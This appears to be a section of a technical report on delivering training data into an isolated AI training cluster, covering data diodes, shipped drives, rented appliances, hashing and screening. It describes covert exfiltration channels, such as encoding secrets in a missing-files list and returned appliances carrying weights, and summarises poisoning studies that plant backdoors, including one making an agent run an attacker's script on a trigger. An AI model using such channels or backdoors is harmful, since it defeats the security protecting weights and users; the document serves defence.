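Some files may arrive damaged no matter how well an operator tunes the receiver. One remedy is to send everything again. Suppose a petabyte consists of a million 1 GB files, and transfers fail as often as they did with lidi's default settings. About 55,000 files would fail on the first pass. If the failures on each pass are independent, about 3,000 files would still be missing after the second pass, 170 after the third and nine after the fourth. Each pass takes as long as the first, and the receiver will get most files several times, which does no harm if it recognizes the ones it already has.

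The other remedy is for a person to carry a list of missing files out of the isolated environment so that the sender can resend only those files. In this example, the second pass would carry 55 TB instead of 1 PB, and the third about 3 TB. Recovery would add about 6% to the data sent.

But the list of missing files is also an outbound channel. Malicious software on the inside could encode a message by choosing which files to falsely report as missing. Choosing 55,000 files from a million can encode about 38 KB, which is tiny compared with 2 TB of weights but plenty for passwords or encryption keys. Choosing four files from a million encodes only about 75 bits, and a person can read a list that short and type it in on the other side. A developer using such a list therefore has a security reason, as well as a practical one, to keep losses low. It can also keep the receiving server outside the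 Weight Enclave, so that the machine producing the list has no access to the weights.

Developers can combine the two methods by sending everything twice and using the list for whatever is still missing. If the list is still long, the receiver may have a fault, which staff should probably fix before sending more data.

### Speeds on sale

Diodes at 1 and 10 Gb/s are established products, and several are certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a plus sign means the product meets some requirements beyond its level. NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023) describes the Fox DataDiode, which is available at both speeds with an EAL7+ certificate. Nexor also sells diodes at both speeds, certified either to EAL7+ or under a British government scheme called CAPS.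 OPSWAT's *Diode X* runs at up to 10 Gb/s, with EAL4+ certification. The Arbit module runs at 10 Gb/s. Its entry in NATO's product catalogue, *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, lists a 2026 certificate and Danish approval for material up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification.

Faster products are newer or have fewer approvals. Thales' *Elips Secure Diode* reaches 25 Gb/s and is approved for NATO Secret and EU Secret. Owl Cyber Defense's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) lists models at 10, 50 and 100 Gb/s and includes AI model training as one use. The 100 Gb/s model is a pair of network cards in two Dell servers, and its certification was pending in August 2025, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent 2U Data Diode* (2025). In January, Patton (2026) announced a 100 Gb/s one-way optical module that plugs into the buyer's own equipment, with delivery expected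 in April.

| Product | Maximum rate | Certification or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fox DataDiode | 1 or 10 Gb/s | EAL7+ |
| Nexor Data Diode | 1 or 10 Gb/s | EAL7+ or CAPS |
| OPSWAT Diode X | 0.1, 1 or 10 Gb/s | EAL4+ |
| Arbit Data Diode 10GbE | 10 Gb/s | EAL7+, Cosmic Top Secret |
| Thales Elips SD | 25 Gb/s | NATO Secret, EU Secret |
| Owl Talon Torrent | 10, 50 or 100 Gb/s | pending for the 100 Gb/s model in August 2025 |
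| Patton QSFX-100DD | 100 Gb/s | none named at launch |

A data diode's certificate covers secrecy but may not cover delivery. Arbit's security target, for example, guarantees that no information flows backward but explicitly does not guarantee that data entering the device will come out the other end.

### Goodput compared with line rate

The speeds in the table are vendors' maximum rates. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors don't publish reliability data for their products, and there appears to be no public independent measurement of a one-way link at 100 Gb/s. The 10 Gb/s figure for lidi comes from the developers of the modified version.

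The best evidence on actual diodes is for 1 Gb/s links. Dividing the data in each of Story and den Besten's transfers by the average time gives the goodput. For 100 Gb/s, the nearest substitute is evidence from ordinary two-way links. *Reexamining Paradigms of End-to-End Data Movement* (Fang, Stitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2018 trial that moved 1 PB in 29 hours over a 5,000-mile loop, with encryption and checksums, and a later production link between Switzerland and California. Fang works for Zettar, which sells the transfer software.

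| System | Line rate | Goodput | Share of line rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lidi, 2% repair data | 1 Gb/s, one-way | 0.90 Gb/s | 90% | 71 of 10,000 transfers failed |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 1 Gb/s, one-way | 0.62 Gb/s | 62% | none of 10,000 failed |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 1 Gb/s, one-way | 0.43 Gb/s | 43% | none of 10,000 failed |
| UDPcast, 25% repair data | 1 Gb/s, one-way | 0.25 Gb/s | 25% | none of 10,000 failed |
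| Zettar, 2018 trial | 100 Gb/s, two-way | 76.6 Gb/s | 77% | 1 PB delivered |
| Zettar, production link | 100 Gb/s, two-way | about 84 Gb/s | 84% | routine use |

The lidi results are close to the theoretical limit. Headers and the gaps between Ethernet packets use about 5% of a link when packets are 1,500 bytes long. Adding 2% repair data lowers the limit to 93% of the line rate, and lidi achieved 90%. Adding 50% lowers it to 63%, and lidi achieved 62%. The link was busy nearly all the time, so the extra repair packets explain almost all of the drop from 90% to 62%. With a receiver tuned to lose few packets, lidi could use 2% repair data and keep most of the bandwidth.

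Story and den Besten wrote pydiode themselves. It is less than half as fast as lidi with default settings, but it may suit a cautious developer better because there is less code to examine. pydiode has 1,887 lines of Python and needs only Python's standard library, while lidi has 3,592 lines of its own and relies on other packages with another 887,355. The receiving program runs inside the isolated environment and processes everything that arrives, so a developer would probably want to examine it as closely as the code in a Weight Enclave, which the SL5 draft requires to be tested and signed.

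For planning, 80% of the line rate seems a fair estimate for a well-tuned link at 10 or 100 Gb/s. It lies between the two Zettar results and below what lidi's default settings achieved at 1 Gb/s. The estimate is much less certain at 100 Gb/s, because Zettar's software uses TCP and can slow down or resend data when the receiver has trouble.

### Parallel links, storage and processors

A developer that needs 100 Gb/s can install ten 10 Gb/s diodes instead of one 100 Gb/s diode, give each its own pair of servers, and divide the files among them. The links don't need to coordinate, and if one fails, the other nine keep working. Each receiver handles about 830,000 standard packets a second instead of 8.3 million. The developer can also choose hardware that already has an EAL7+ certificate. Ten diodes at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, plus twenty servers, which is little compared with the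 cost of a frontier training cluster.

Adding links helps only while the computers at both ends can keep up. At 3 Gb/s per thread, encoding 100 Gb/s would take more than 30 threads. Storage in the staging area has to read 12.5 GB/s, and storage inside the isolated environment has to write at the same rate. Fang and colleagues found that once the network is fast enough, storage is most often the bottleneck, usually on the writing side. If the receiver doesn't compute hashes as the data arrives, checking them can add another 12.5 GB/s of reading.

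Their solution is a burst buffer, a set of fast solid-state drives that takes in data at network speed and passes it on to slower main storage. One of their servers has 51.2 TB of these drives, which would fill in 68 minutes at 100 Gb/s if nothing drained them. If main storage drains them at 80 Gb/s, they fill in a little under six hours, but a petabyte takes much longer than that to transfer. Once the buffer was full, a sender on an ordinary network would automatically slow down to 80 Gb/s, but a sender on a diode would keep transmitting at 100 Gb/s, and the receiver would lose a fifth of the data arriving from then on.

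OPSWAT's *TCP Streaming with MetaDefender Optical Diode* describes this failure in a commercial product and suggests limiting the bit rate. Pukšta had a similar problem with a one-way protocol built on RaptorQ. The sender was about as fast as a modern web connection, but the receiver couldn't keep up. The operator therefore has to measure the speed that the slowest part of the receiving side can sustain for hours, and set the sender below that speed before the transfer starts.

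## Shipping drives and transfer appliances

A drive carried into an isolated environment works as a one-way link, as long as nobody carries it out again. It also handles slow storage better than a data diode does, because the data stays on the drive until the storage inside can accept it. The drawback is that staff have to copy the whole corpus onto drives and then off again, which for a large corpus can take much longer than the journey.

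The developer can buy drives or rent a transfer appliance, a rugged case that holds drives and a small computer to manage them. Cloud companies built these appliances mainly to load customers' data into the companies' own data centers, so the appliances are less suitable for a private isolated cluster than one would expect from their capacities.

### How many drives 10 PB needs

Seagate makes hard drives of up to 44 TB. Two large cloud companies were the first buyers, according to *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* in Tom's Hardware, which guesses that the drives sustain about 300 MB/s.

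Solid-state drives (SSDs) now hold much more data than they used to. Micron's largest holds 245 TB, with peak speeds of 13 GB/s for reading and 3 GB/s for writing, according to HotHardware's *Micron ships 245TB SSD*. Kioxia sells a drive with almost the same capacity and speeds, described in StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record*.

| | 44 TB hard drive | 245 TB SSD |
|---|---|---|
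| Time to fill | 41 hours | 23 hours |
| Time to read back | 41 hours | 5 hours |
| Drives for tokenized text (160 TB) | 4 | 1 |
| Drives for multimodal set (3 PB) | 69 | 13 |
| Drives for raw crawl (10 PB) | 228 | 41 |

These counts assume full drives and no spares. The hard drive times are optimistic because a hard drive slows down as it fills and the head moves toward the inner tracks. In its advice on fast transfers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts traditional hard drives at 80 to 160 MB/s. At 160 MB/s, filling one 44 TB drive would take more than three days.

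Buying the drives may be difficult. Seagate's chief executive said the company had already allocated the vast majority of its data-center drives through 2028, TweakTown reports. In June, Athow (2026) found in *Where are all 28TB external hard drives?* that Seagate's large external drives had disappeared from retailers. A developer that could get only 28 TB drives would need 358 of them for the raw crawl. Seagate will not start qualifying 50 TB drives until 2027, according to Shilov (2026) in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*.

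Neither Seagate nor Micron appears to publish a price for its largest drive. PC Gamer's *If you're wondering where all the storage is going* gives no price for the Micron SSD, and *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) reports only that Seagate is earning more and more per terabyte. Every additional $10 per terabyte adds $100,000 to the cost of 10 PB.

### From the first copy to the last

Even a new drive can arrive with malicious code on it, so NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the draft SL5 Standard builds on, includes an option to wipe portable drives before connecting them. Wiping a drive doesn't clean its firmware, the software that runs the drive itself, so the developer also has to trust the supplier.

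Staff then copy the corpus onto the drives, preferably as large files, because each file adds a fixed amount of work. AWS's *Best practices for using a Snowball Edge device* recommends bundling files smaller than 1 MB. Crawl archives and tokenized shards are usually large already, but the 5 billion images in the multimodal set average only 200 KB. Bundling them at AWS's suggested maximum of 10,000 files per bundle would produce 500,000 files of about 2 GB each. The copying software also records each file's size and cryptographic hash in a signed list called a manifest.

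The software, or the drive itself, encrypts the data as it writes. The key should travel separately, so that a thief who takes the drives can't read them. Encryption matters more for licensed collections than for a public web crawl. The receiver also needs the manifest to check whether someone has altered the data in transit, because encryption doesn't reliably show this.

Next, staff record the serial numbers and seal the drives in tamper-evident bags or cases. A 3.5-inch hard drive weighs about 0.7 kg, so 228 of them weigh about 160 kg before packing, which a van can carry. A named person should be responsible for the drives throughout the trip, and the sender should keep its own copy of the corpus until the receiver has verified the delivery.

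On arrival, staff compare the seals and serial numbers with the sender's record and take the drives to the staging area for screening. Some of the data may be unreadable. Manufacturers typically rate data-center hard drives at no more than one unreadable sector per 10^15 bits read, so reading the ten-petabyte raw crawl (8 × 10^16 bits) once could turn up 80 unreadable sectors. SSDs are typically rated at one per 10^17 bits, which lowers the figure to about one.

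Spare drives can repair these errors much as repair packets do on a one-way link. If the sender fills two spare drives with data computed from every ten data drives, the receiver can rebuild any two drives missing from that group of twelve. The raw crawl would then need 274 hard drives instead of 228.

Once the data has passed screening, staff take the drives across the boundary, copy the files to cluster storage and check each file against the manifest. If a file is damaged beyond repair, they can ask the sender for another copy. As with a one-way link, the request should be short enough for a person to check.

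The drives now have to stay, but staff don't have to destroy them straight away. Staff can erase the drives and use them as extra storage inside the cluster, which is attractive when new drives are scarce. A developer could also ship complete storage servers and plug them in, which avoids the last copying step. It would then have to inspect whole servers at the boundary, which is harder than inspecting drives.

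### Copying many drives at once

If staff write n drives at the same time and later read n drives at the same time, a delivery takes

T = V / (n × w) + t + V / (n × r)

where V is the volume in bytes, w and r are the write and read speeds of one drive, and t is the time in transit. The table applies this to 10 PB with two days in transit. It assumes that the storage at both ends can keep up and that staff swap drives without delay.

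| Drives connected at once | Writing | Reading | Total | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hard drives | 38.6 days | 38.6 days | 79 days | 12 Gb/s |
| 42 hard drives | 9.2 days | 9.2 days | 20 days | 45 Gb/s |
| 228 hard drives | 1.7 days | 1.7 days | 5.4 days | 170 Gb/s |
| 5 SSDs | 7.7 days | 1.8 days | 11.5 days | 81 Gb/s |
| 41 SSDs | 0.9 days | 0.2 days | 3.2 days | 290 Gb/s |

A faster courier would save almost no time with ten hard drives connected at a time, because the drives spend only two of the 79 days in transit. If all 41 SSDs are connected at once, transit takes up most of the total time.

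Few developers could reach the fastest rates, because writing 228 hard drives at once requires storage that supplies 68 GB/s. If the storage supplies 12.5 GB/s, enough to fill a 100 Gb/s link, 42 hard drives or five SSDs use all of it. Each copy of the raw crawl then takes 9.3 days, even if more drives are connected.

Sending the corpus in batches saves time, because staff at the receiving end can read the first batch while staff at the sending end write the second. With ten batches and the same 12.5 GB/s storage at each end, the delivery takes about 12 days instead of 20.5.

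### AWS Snowball Edge

AWS's Snowball Edge is the best-known appliance. Its current storage model holds 210 TB on SSDs, and customers rent it by the job. In an import job, the customer fills the device and ships it to AWS, which copies the data into its storage service, S3. In an export job, AWS fills the device from S3 and ships it to the customer.

Only an export job brings data to a private cluster, so the developer must already have the corpus in AWS's cloud. This isn't a large obstacle for public web data, since Common Crawl hosts its archive there. AWS may take up to four weeks to prepare a device, and loading it for an export can take up to a week. Standard shipping adds two days.

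Loading speeds vary a great deal. AWS rates the 210 TB device at up to 1.5 GB/s, which would fill it in 39 hours. StorageReview's *Getting Data to the Cloud Faster with AWS Snowball Edge Devices* reports that copying 200 files of 191 GB each onto the older 80 TB model took about four days. That is about 110 MB/s, or 9% of the capacity of the 10 Gb/s port, and at that rate a 210 TB device would take 22 days to fill. StorageReview used AWS's graphical tool for convenience and expected the command line to be faster. Shipping took another two days and the import two more.

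AWS reports that its engineers transferred data faster by writing to several devices at once, reaching 1.8 GB/s with a cluster of four, or about 0.45 GB/s per device. AWS also advises customers who want more speed to start by running several copying processes at the same time.

For large projects, AWS estimates that customers can move 2 PB a month with the 210 TB device. At that rate, an average of about 6 Gb/s, the raw crawl would take five months. The estimate is for migrations into AWS's cloud, so an isolated cluster might do better or worse.

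### What AWS offers instead

Since November 7, 2025, AWS has supplied Snowball devices only to existing customers. In 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics (2024), it retired Snowmobile, which moved data by 18-wheeler truck. AWS says it made these cuts because networks have become much faster and customers strongly prefer to move data over them.

AWS advises new customers with data on drives to use an AWS partner or a Data Transfer Terminal. A terminal is a room in a data center with a fast connection to AWS's network. Customers reserve it for up to 24 hours, bring their own drives and computers, and take everything away afterward. AWS added six locations in February, bringing the total to ten (AWS, 2026).

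Each terminal has at least two 100 Gb/s ports. AWS tells customers to subtract 15% for overhead, which leaves about 10.6 GB/s per port, or 918 TB a day. AWS's *Pricing overview* lists $300 per port-hour for transfers within North America, so moving 10 PB would cost about $78,000 and take 11 days on one port.

AWS presents the terminals mainly as a place to upload data, which doesn't help a private cluster. But in its advice on fast transfers, AWS describes them as moving data "to or from the cloud". If AWS allows large downloads, a developer could fill its own drives at a terminal and wouldn't have to return them, though it might have to pay fees for taking data out of S3.

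### Azure and Google

Microsoft and Google still rent appliances to new customers. The table compares their largest models with Snowball.

| | AWS Snowball Edge | Azure Data Box 525 | Google TA300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable capacity | 210 TB | 525 TB | 300 TB |
| Devices for 10 PB | 48 | 20 | 34 |
| Rated speed | 1.5 GB/s | about 7 GB/s | not listed |
| Export jobs | existing customers only | yes | yes, in the US |
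| Stated timing | up to 4 weeks to prepare | 1–2 business days to prepare, 2–3 days to deliver | about 3 weeks from start to finish |

Microsoft charges no service or shipping fee if the customer returns the 525 TB device within 20 days, though exports incur the usual charges for taking data out of its cloud. Its product page lists the device's speed as 7 GB/s in one place and 7 Gb/s in another, an eightfold difference. Filling the device would take 21 hours at the higher speed and almost seven days at the lower one. The higher figure is probably correct, since the device has a 100 Gb/s port and fast SSDs, but a developer should test one device before scheduling shipments of twenty. Microsoft has been replacing its older hardware and set May 31, 2025, as the retirement date for the 80 TB model in the US, the EU, the UK and Canada.

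Google's appliance is smaller. Google Cloud's *Specifications* lists a shipping weight of 29 kg for the rack-mounted version, so the 34 appliances needed for the raw crawl would weigh almost a metric ton. Exports became generally available in the US in December 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Transfer Appliance version 4.0 release notes*.

### Appliances that have to go back

A rented appliance has to go back to its owner, which conflicts with the rule that a drive never leaves the isolated environment. AWS doesn't sell Snowballs, and it locks any device whose job isn't finished within 360 days. A 525 TB appliance returned after being connected to a compromised cluster could carry out more than 250 copies of a 2 TB model.

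Erasing the appliance doesn't fully solve this problem. AWS and Microsoft erase devices after getting them back, when any stolen data has already left the site. Since March 2026, Microsoft has also issued an erasure certificate for every completed order (Gaynor, 2026, *Data Box*), which is useful to an auditor but also comes after the device has left. Google lets customers erase an appliance before they return it, but the developer would still have to trust Google's software to reach every part of the device where an attacker might have hidden data.

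An appliance is also much more complicated than a drive. The developer would be connecting a powerful computer that it did not build and cannot fully inspect. According to AWS, the 210 TB Snowball has 104 virtual processors and 416 GB of memory. It detects tampering with its hardware and software, but these checks are meant to assure AWS rather than the developer.

The practical solution is to connect the appliance only in the staging area. Staff copy the data onto the developer's own storage, then disconnect the appliance and send it back. After screening, approved data enters the isolated environment over a one-way link or on drives the developer owns. The appliance never connects to that environment, so returning it reveals nothing about the weights. This requires copying the corpus one extra time, which takes 9.3 days for 10 PB at 12.5 GB/s, but screening has to read all the data anyway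 and can run during the copy.

### Government rules for media

Governments face the same problem with classified systems. The usual practice in the United States is to treat a writable drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system, even if they only meant to read from it. Write-protected media can be an exception, because the system can't write to them. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a drive behind a hardware write blocker, a device that passes read commands and blocks write commands. But the developer would then depend on the blocker working perfectly, and keeping the drive is simpler.

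NIST's guidelines for erasing media, known as 800-88, are the standard that AWS and Microsoft cite for returned appliances. They describe three levels of treatment:

- Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands and protects against simple recovery tools.
- Purging uses stronger methods, such as erasing the key of an encrypted drive, and should defeat even a laboratory.
- Destroying makes the drive itself unusable.

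The National Security Agency (NSA) generally requires organizations to destroy storage devices that held classified data. Under its rules, staff must demagnetize hard drives and then physically damage them, and must grind SSDs into particles about 2 mm across.

Seagate's newest drives use heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly heats a material that is otherwise very hard to magnetize. An ordinary demagnetizer may be too weak to erase this material, so a developer following the NSA's approach might have to shred or burn the drives.

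These rules apply to government secrets, and a private developer can choose its own. Purging seems sufficient for a drive that will stay in the cluster as storage. If a drive fails and has to leave, destroying it first is safer, since staff may be unable to erase it or confirm that the erasure worked.

### Drives flown to Malaysia and from the South Pole

Huang and Lin (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (*Wall Street Journal*) that four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, which US export controls kept it from buying in China. Its engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data, and they chose to fly it over because they judged that sending it over the internet could take months.

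The engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid arousing suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a similar trip the year before, the drives had traveled in one piece of luggage. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. After the reports appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

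Accounts differ on how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin write that the drives "contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all 60 drives combined, or about 1.3 TB each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* assigned 80 TB to each drive and arrived at 4.8 PB, which many others repeated.

The larger figure is almost certainly wrong. The biggest hard drives of 2025 held 32 to 36 TB, according to Blocks and Files' *Kioxia unveils highest capacity SSD at 245.76 TB*, so 60 could have held at most 2.2 PB. Larger SSDs existed, but 60 would have been very expensive, and Huang and Lin describe hard drives. The smaller figure also fits the engineers' estimate for an internet transfer, since 80 TB would take about two and a half months at 100 megabits per second.

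The company spread 80 TB over 60 drives, although three of the largest could have held it. Small drives are cheaper and easier to buy, and the company may have packed duplicates. Using more drives also makes the data faster to unload. At 150 MB/s per drive, reading 80 TB would take two and a half hours with all 60 drives connected at once, but more than two days with three large drives.

Astronomers have shipped far more than 80 TB. In April 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories, recorded several petabytes of data that were used to make the first image of a black hole. The observatories shipped the data on hard drives to processing centers in Massachusetts and Germany. The drives from the South Pole waited months because planes could not collect them during the Antarctic winter.

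## Checking and screening a corpus at the boundary

Cryptographic checks can prove that the files arriving inside are exactly the ones staff approved, and they take little compute even at 10 PB. They don't show whether the content was safe to approve. Nobody has a reliable way to check that, and a few hundred malicious documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Proving that the files match

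Staff in the staging area compute a cryptographic hash of each file and record the hash, typically 32 bytes long, in the manifest. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Computers inside the isolated environment recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest.

Hashes can reveal accidental corruption, but an attacker who can alter a file in transit can probably alter the manifest too, so someone has to sign it. The signer uses a private key that stays outside the cluster. Staff install the matching public key inside when they build the cluster, and that key can check signatures but can't create them. The private key should sit on a separate device that takes two people to operate, so that an attacker who controls one staging computer can't sign a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues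 ask for two-person authorization of sensitive operations on model weights and the keys that protect them, and a developer could extend the rule to incoming data.

If the raw crawl is split into 1 GB files, its manifest has 10 million entries. At 150 bytes each, they total 1.5 GB, which takes 1.2 seconds to send over a perfect 10 Gb/s link. The sender can therefore send the manifest many times, which is worth doing because a receiver without it can't tell that a file never arrived.

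A hash tree lets the receiver check files before it has the whole manifest. The sender hashes every file, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Any change to any file changes the root, so the sender needs to sign only the 32-byte root. With 10 million files, the receiver can check one file against the root using 24 other hashes (768 bytes), which the sender can attach to the file.

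The root is also short enough to print as 64 characters and carry in on paper. An attacker would then have to tamper with the paper as well as steal the signing key. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, gives a separately supplied hash as an example of an integrity check.

The isolated environment can check files against the manifest without sending a reply. The software moves matching files to cluster storage, leaves mismatched files on the receiving server, and deletes any files the manifest doesn't list. This produces an exact list of missing files, and staff can either wait for another pass or carry a short request out of the environment. The software should also reject any manifest with an old delivery number. Otherwise, an attacker could replay a properly signed delivery that contains files staff have since withdrawn.

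A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash is computed. If staff screen a file on Monday and hash it on Tuesday, an attacker can swap the file in between, so the software should screen and hash the same copy in one pass.

Data can also change before it reaches the staging area. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can serve new images to anyone who later downloads the set. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, at roughly $60. If the list includes a hash for each image, downloaders can detect the swap, but they will also reject images that a website has only resized.

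### Hashing at 100 Gb/s

Hashing data as it arrives over a 100 Gb/s link, which delivers 12.5 GB/s, needs only a few processor cores. eBACS measured how many clock cycles per byte two common hash functions take on a 2021 AMD desktop processor running at 3.9 GHz, the same machine used for the benchmarks in its *Measurements of NISTLWC hash candidates on one machine* (2026).

| Hash function | Cycles per byte | Speed per core | Cores for 100 Gb/s |
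|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 0.78 | 5.0 GB/s | 3 |
| SHA-256 | 2.02 | 1.9 GB/s | 7 |

A 2.5 GHz server processor would need four cores for BLAKE3 or 11 for SHA-256, if it took as many cycles per byte. Both are well below the 30 or more threads needed to encode repair packets at this speed.

SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end, so hashing one file can use only one core. BLAKE3 is a hash tree, so several cores can work on the same file, and a receiver can reject a damaged piece without waiting for the rest. The difference in speed matters less when there are millions of files to spread across the cores.

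### Unreadable sectors

Hard drives are usually rated at one unreadable sector per 10^15 bits read, so reading 1 PB (8 × 10^15 bits) at that rate would turn up about eight. If errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole petabyte without one is e^−8, or about 1 in 3,000. Reading a full 44 TB drive carries a 30% chance of hitting at least one unreadable sector. Most drives probably do better than their rating, but a delivery plan shouldn't depend on that.

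Eight damaged sectors typically hold only 32 KB, but each one makes the hash check fail for its whole file. If they fall in eight different 1 GB files, the corpus can lose 8 GB of data.

Parity drives can repair this damage, but a group of ten data drives needs two of them. If a 44 TB drive dies in transit and the group has only one parity drive, staff have to read the other ten drives in full to rebuild it. At the maximum rated error rate, those 440 TB would contain three or four unreadable sectors, which the group could not repair without a second parity drive.

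The manifest also catches wrong data that a drive returns without reporting an error, because the file's hash won't match. The software can then rebuild the file repeatedly, ignoring a different drive each time, until the hash matches.

### What the rules ask of screening

Incoming data can carry ordinary malware. For classified systems, GCSB requires agencies to accept only a defined list of file types, validate the content of each file, and block all executables and active content. It also recommends unpacking archives to inspect the files inside.

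A raw crawl fits these rules badly because web pages are full of scripts. But GCSB also recommends converting files to simpler formats, which often removes exploits, and extracting the text from a web page is one such conversion. Tokenized shards are simpler still, and a program can check that every integer in them belongs to the vocabulary.

Poisoned documents pass all of these checks because they are valid text files. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require screening for adversarial content in everything a model might take in, including text, code, images, audio, video and structured data. They suggest stricter thresholds for training data than for lower-risk material, and they want detectors that resist evasion. People then review whatever the detectors flag or can't process, either all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.

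In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and consider the best available measures insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, the attackers the standard is meant to stop. They want developers to run current detectors while funding research into better ones.

### Ten billion documents in a week

Olmo 3's web corpus has 9.7 billion documents, so 10 billion is a realistic number to plan for. Screening that many in a week means processing about 16,500 per second. At 3.8 KB each, that is only 63 MB/s, which any modern storage system can supply. The compute required depends on what the screener does with each document.

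A small classifier would need 17 cores, assuming each core handles 1,000 documents per second. Running a language model over every document takes far more compute. The documents contain about 8.4 trillion tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.3 × 10^23 operations in total. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the job takes about 560 chips for a week.

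A frontier developer could supply the compute for that. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token, running the smaller model over the same text once adds less than 3% to the training compute. The chips would have to be in the staging area, though, because the training cluster can't access the data until the data passes screening.

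The multimodal set has 5 billion images, and sampling its video at one frame per second adds 7.2 billion frames. Screening them all in a week means checking about 20,000 pictures per second. An attacker could hide content between the sampled frames, unless the model trains only on the frames that were screened.

Human review is harder to scale. If the detectors flag 0.01% of the text documents, reviewers receive 1 million of them. At one minute each, that is 16,700 hours of work, or a 40-hour week for 417 people. At that rate, ten reviewers could get through 24,000 documents in a week, or 2.4% of those flagged. Reviews would probably take longer than a minute, since the average document has about 600 words.

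### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained three models for each combination of model size, token ratio and number of poisoned documents.

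The poison taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of a model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

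The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests, in which they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German and fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

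If 250 poisoned documents were also enough for the 40-trillion-token payload, they would take up 1.7 MB of its 160 TB. But that payload has about 150 times as many tokens as the largest training set in the experiment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The team also didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

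### Harder attacks seem to need more documents

In an October follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behavior in models that had been through post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, using clean data for every later stage. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and any file path containing the word "anthropic" in another.

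When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. Larger models were more vulnerable. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so normal evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

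But 0.1% of that corpus is about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. With 250, the attack failed in every setting Hu and colleagues tried, so 250 documents are not always enough.

The effect of poisoning may depend on more than the number of poisoned documents. The same 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a model trained on 40 billion tokens and 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and results at 0.1% varied a lot between runs, so the difference could be noise. It could also mean that clean data does dilute this kind of poison.

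Fine-tuning experiments suggest that adding clean data doesn't always weaken poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never learned the planted behavior, answering in German, but mixing in clean examples could bring it out. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average training batch held less than one of them. Souly and colleagues' largest models were trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens, far below one per batch, and still learned the backdoor. It isn't obvious which result better predicts what would happen in a frontier run.

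An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse, without any trigger, does need to corrupt a share of the corpus. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The increase is roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under that rule, a few megabytes of corrupt text in 160 TB would do no measurable harm. Screening at corpus scale is therefore mostly a defense against backdoors and other narrow attacks.

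### Why sampling misses the poison

If 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, the rate is one in 40 million. Reviewers who read 24,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 0.06% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 120 million, which would take 1,000 people a year at a minute per document. If 2,500 documents were poisoned, the same search would still take 100 people a year.

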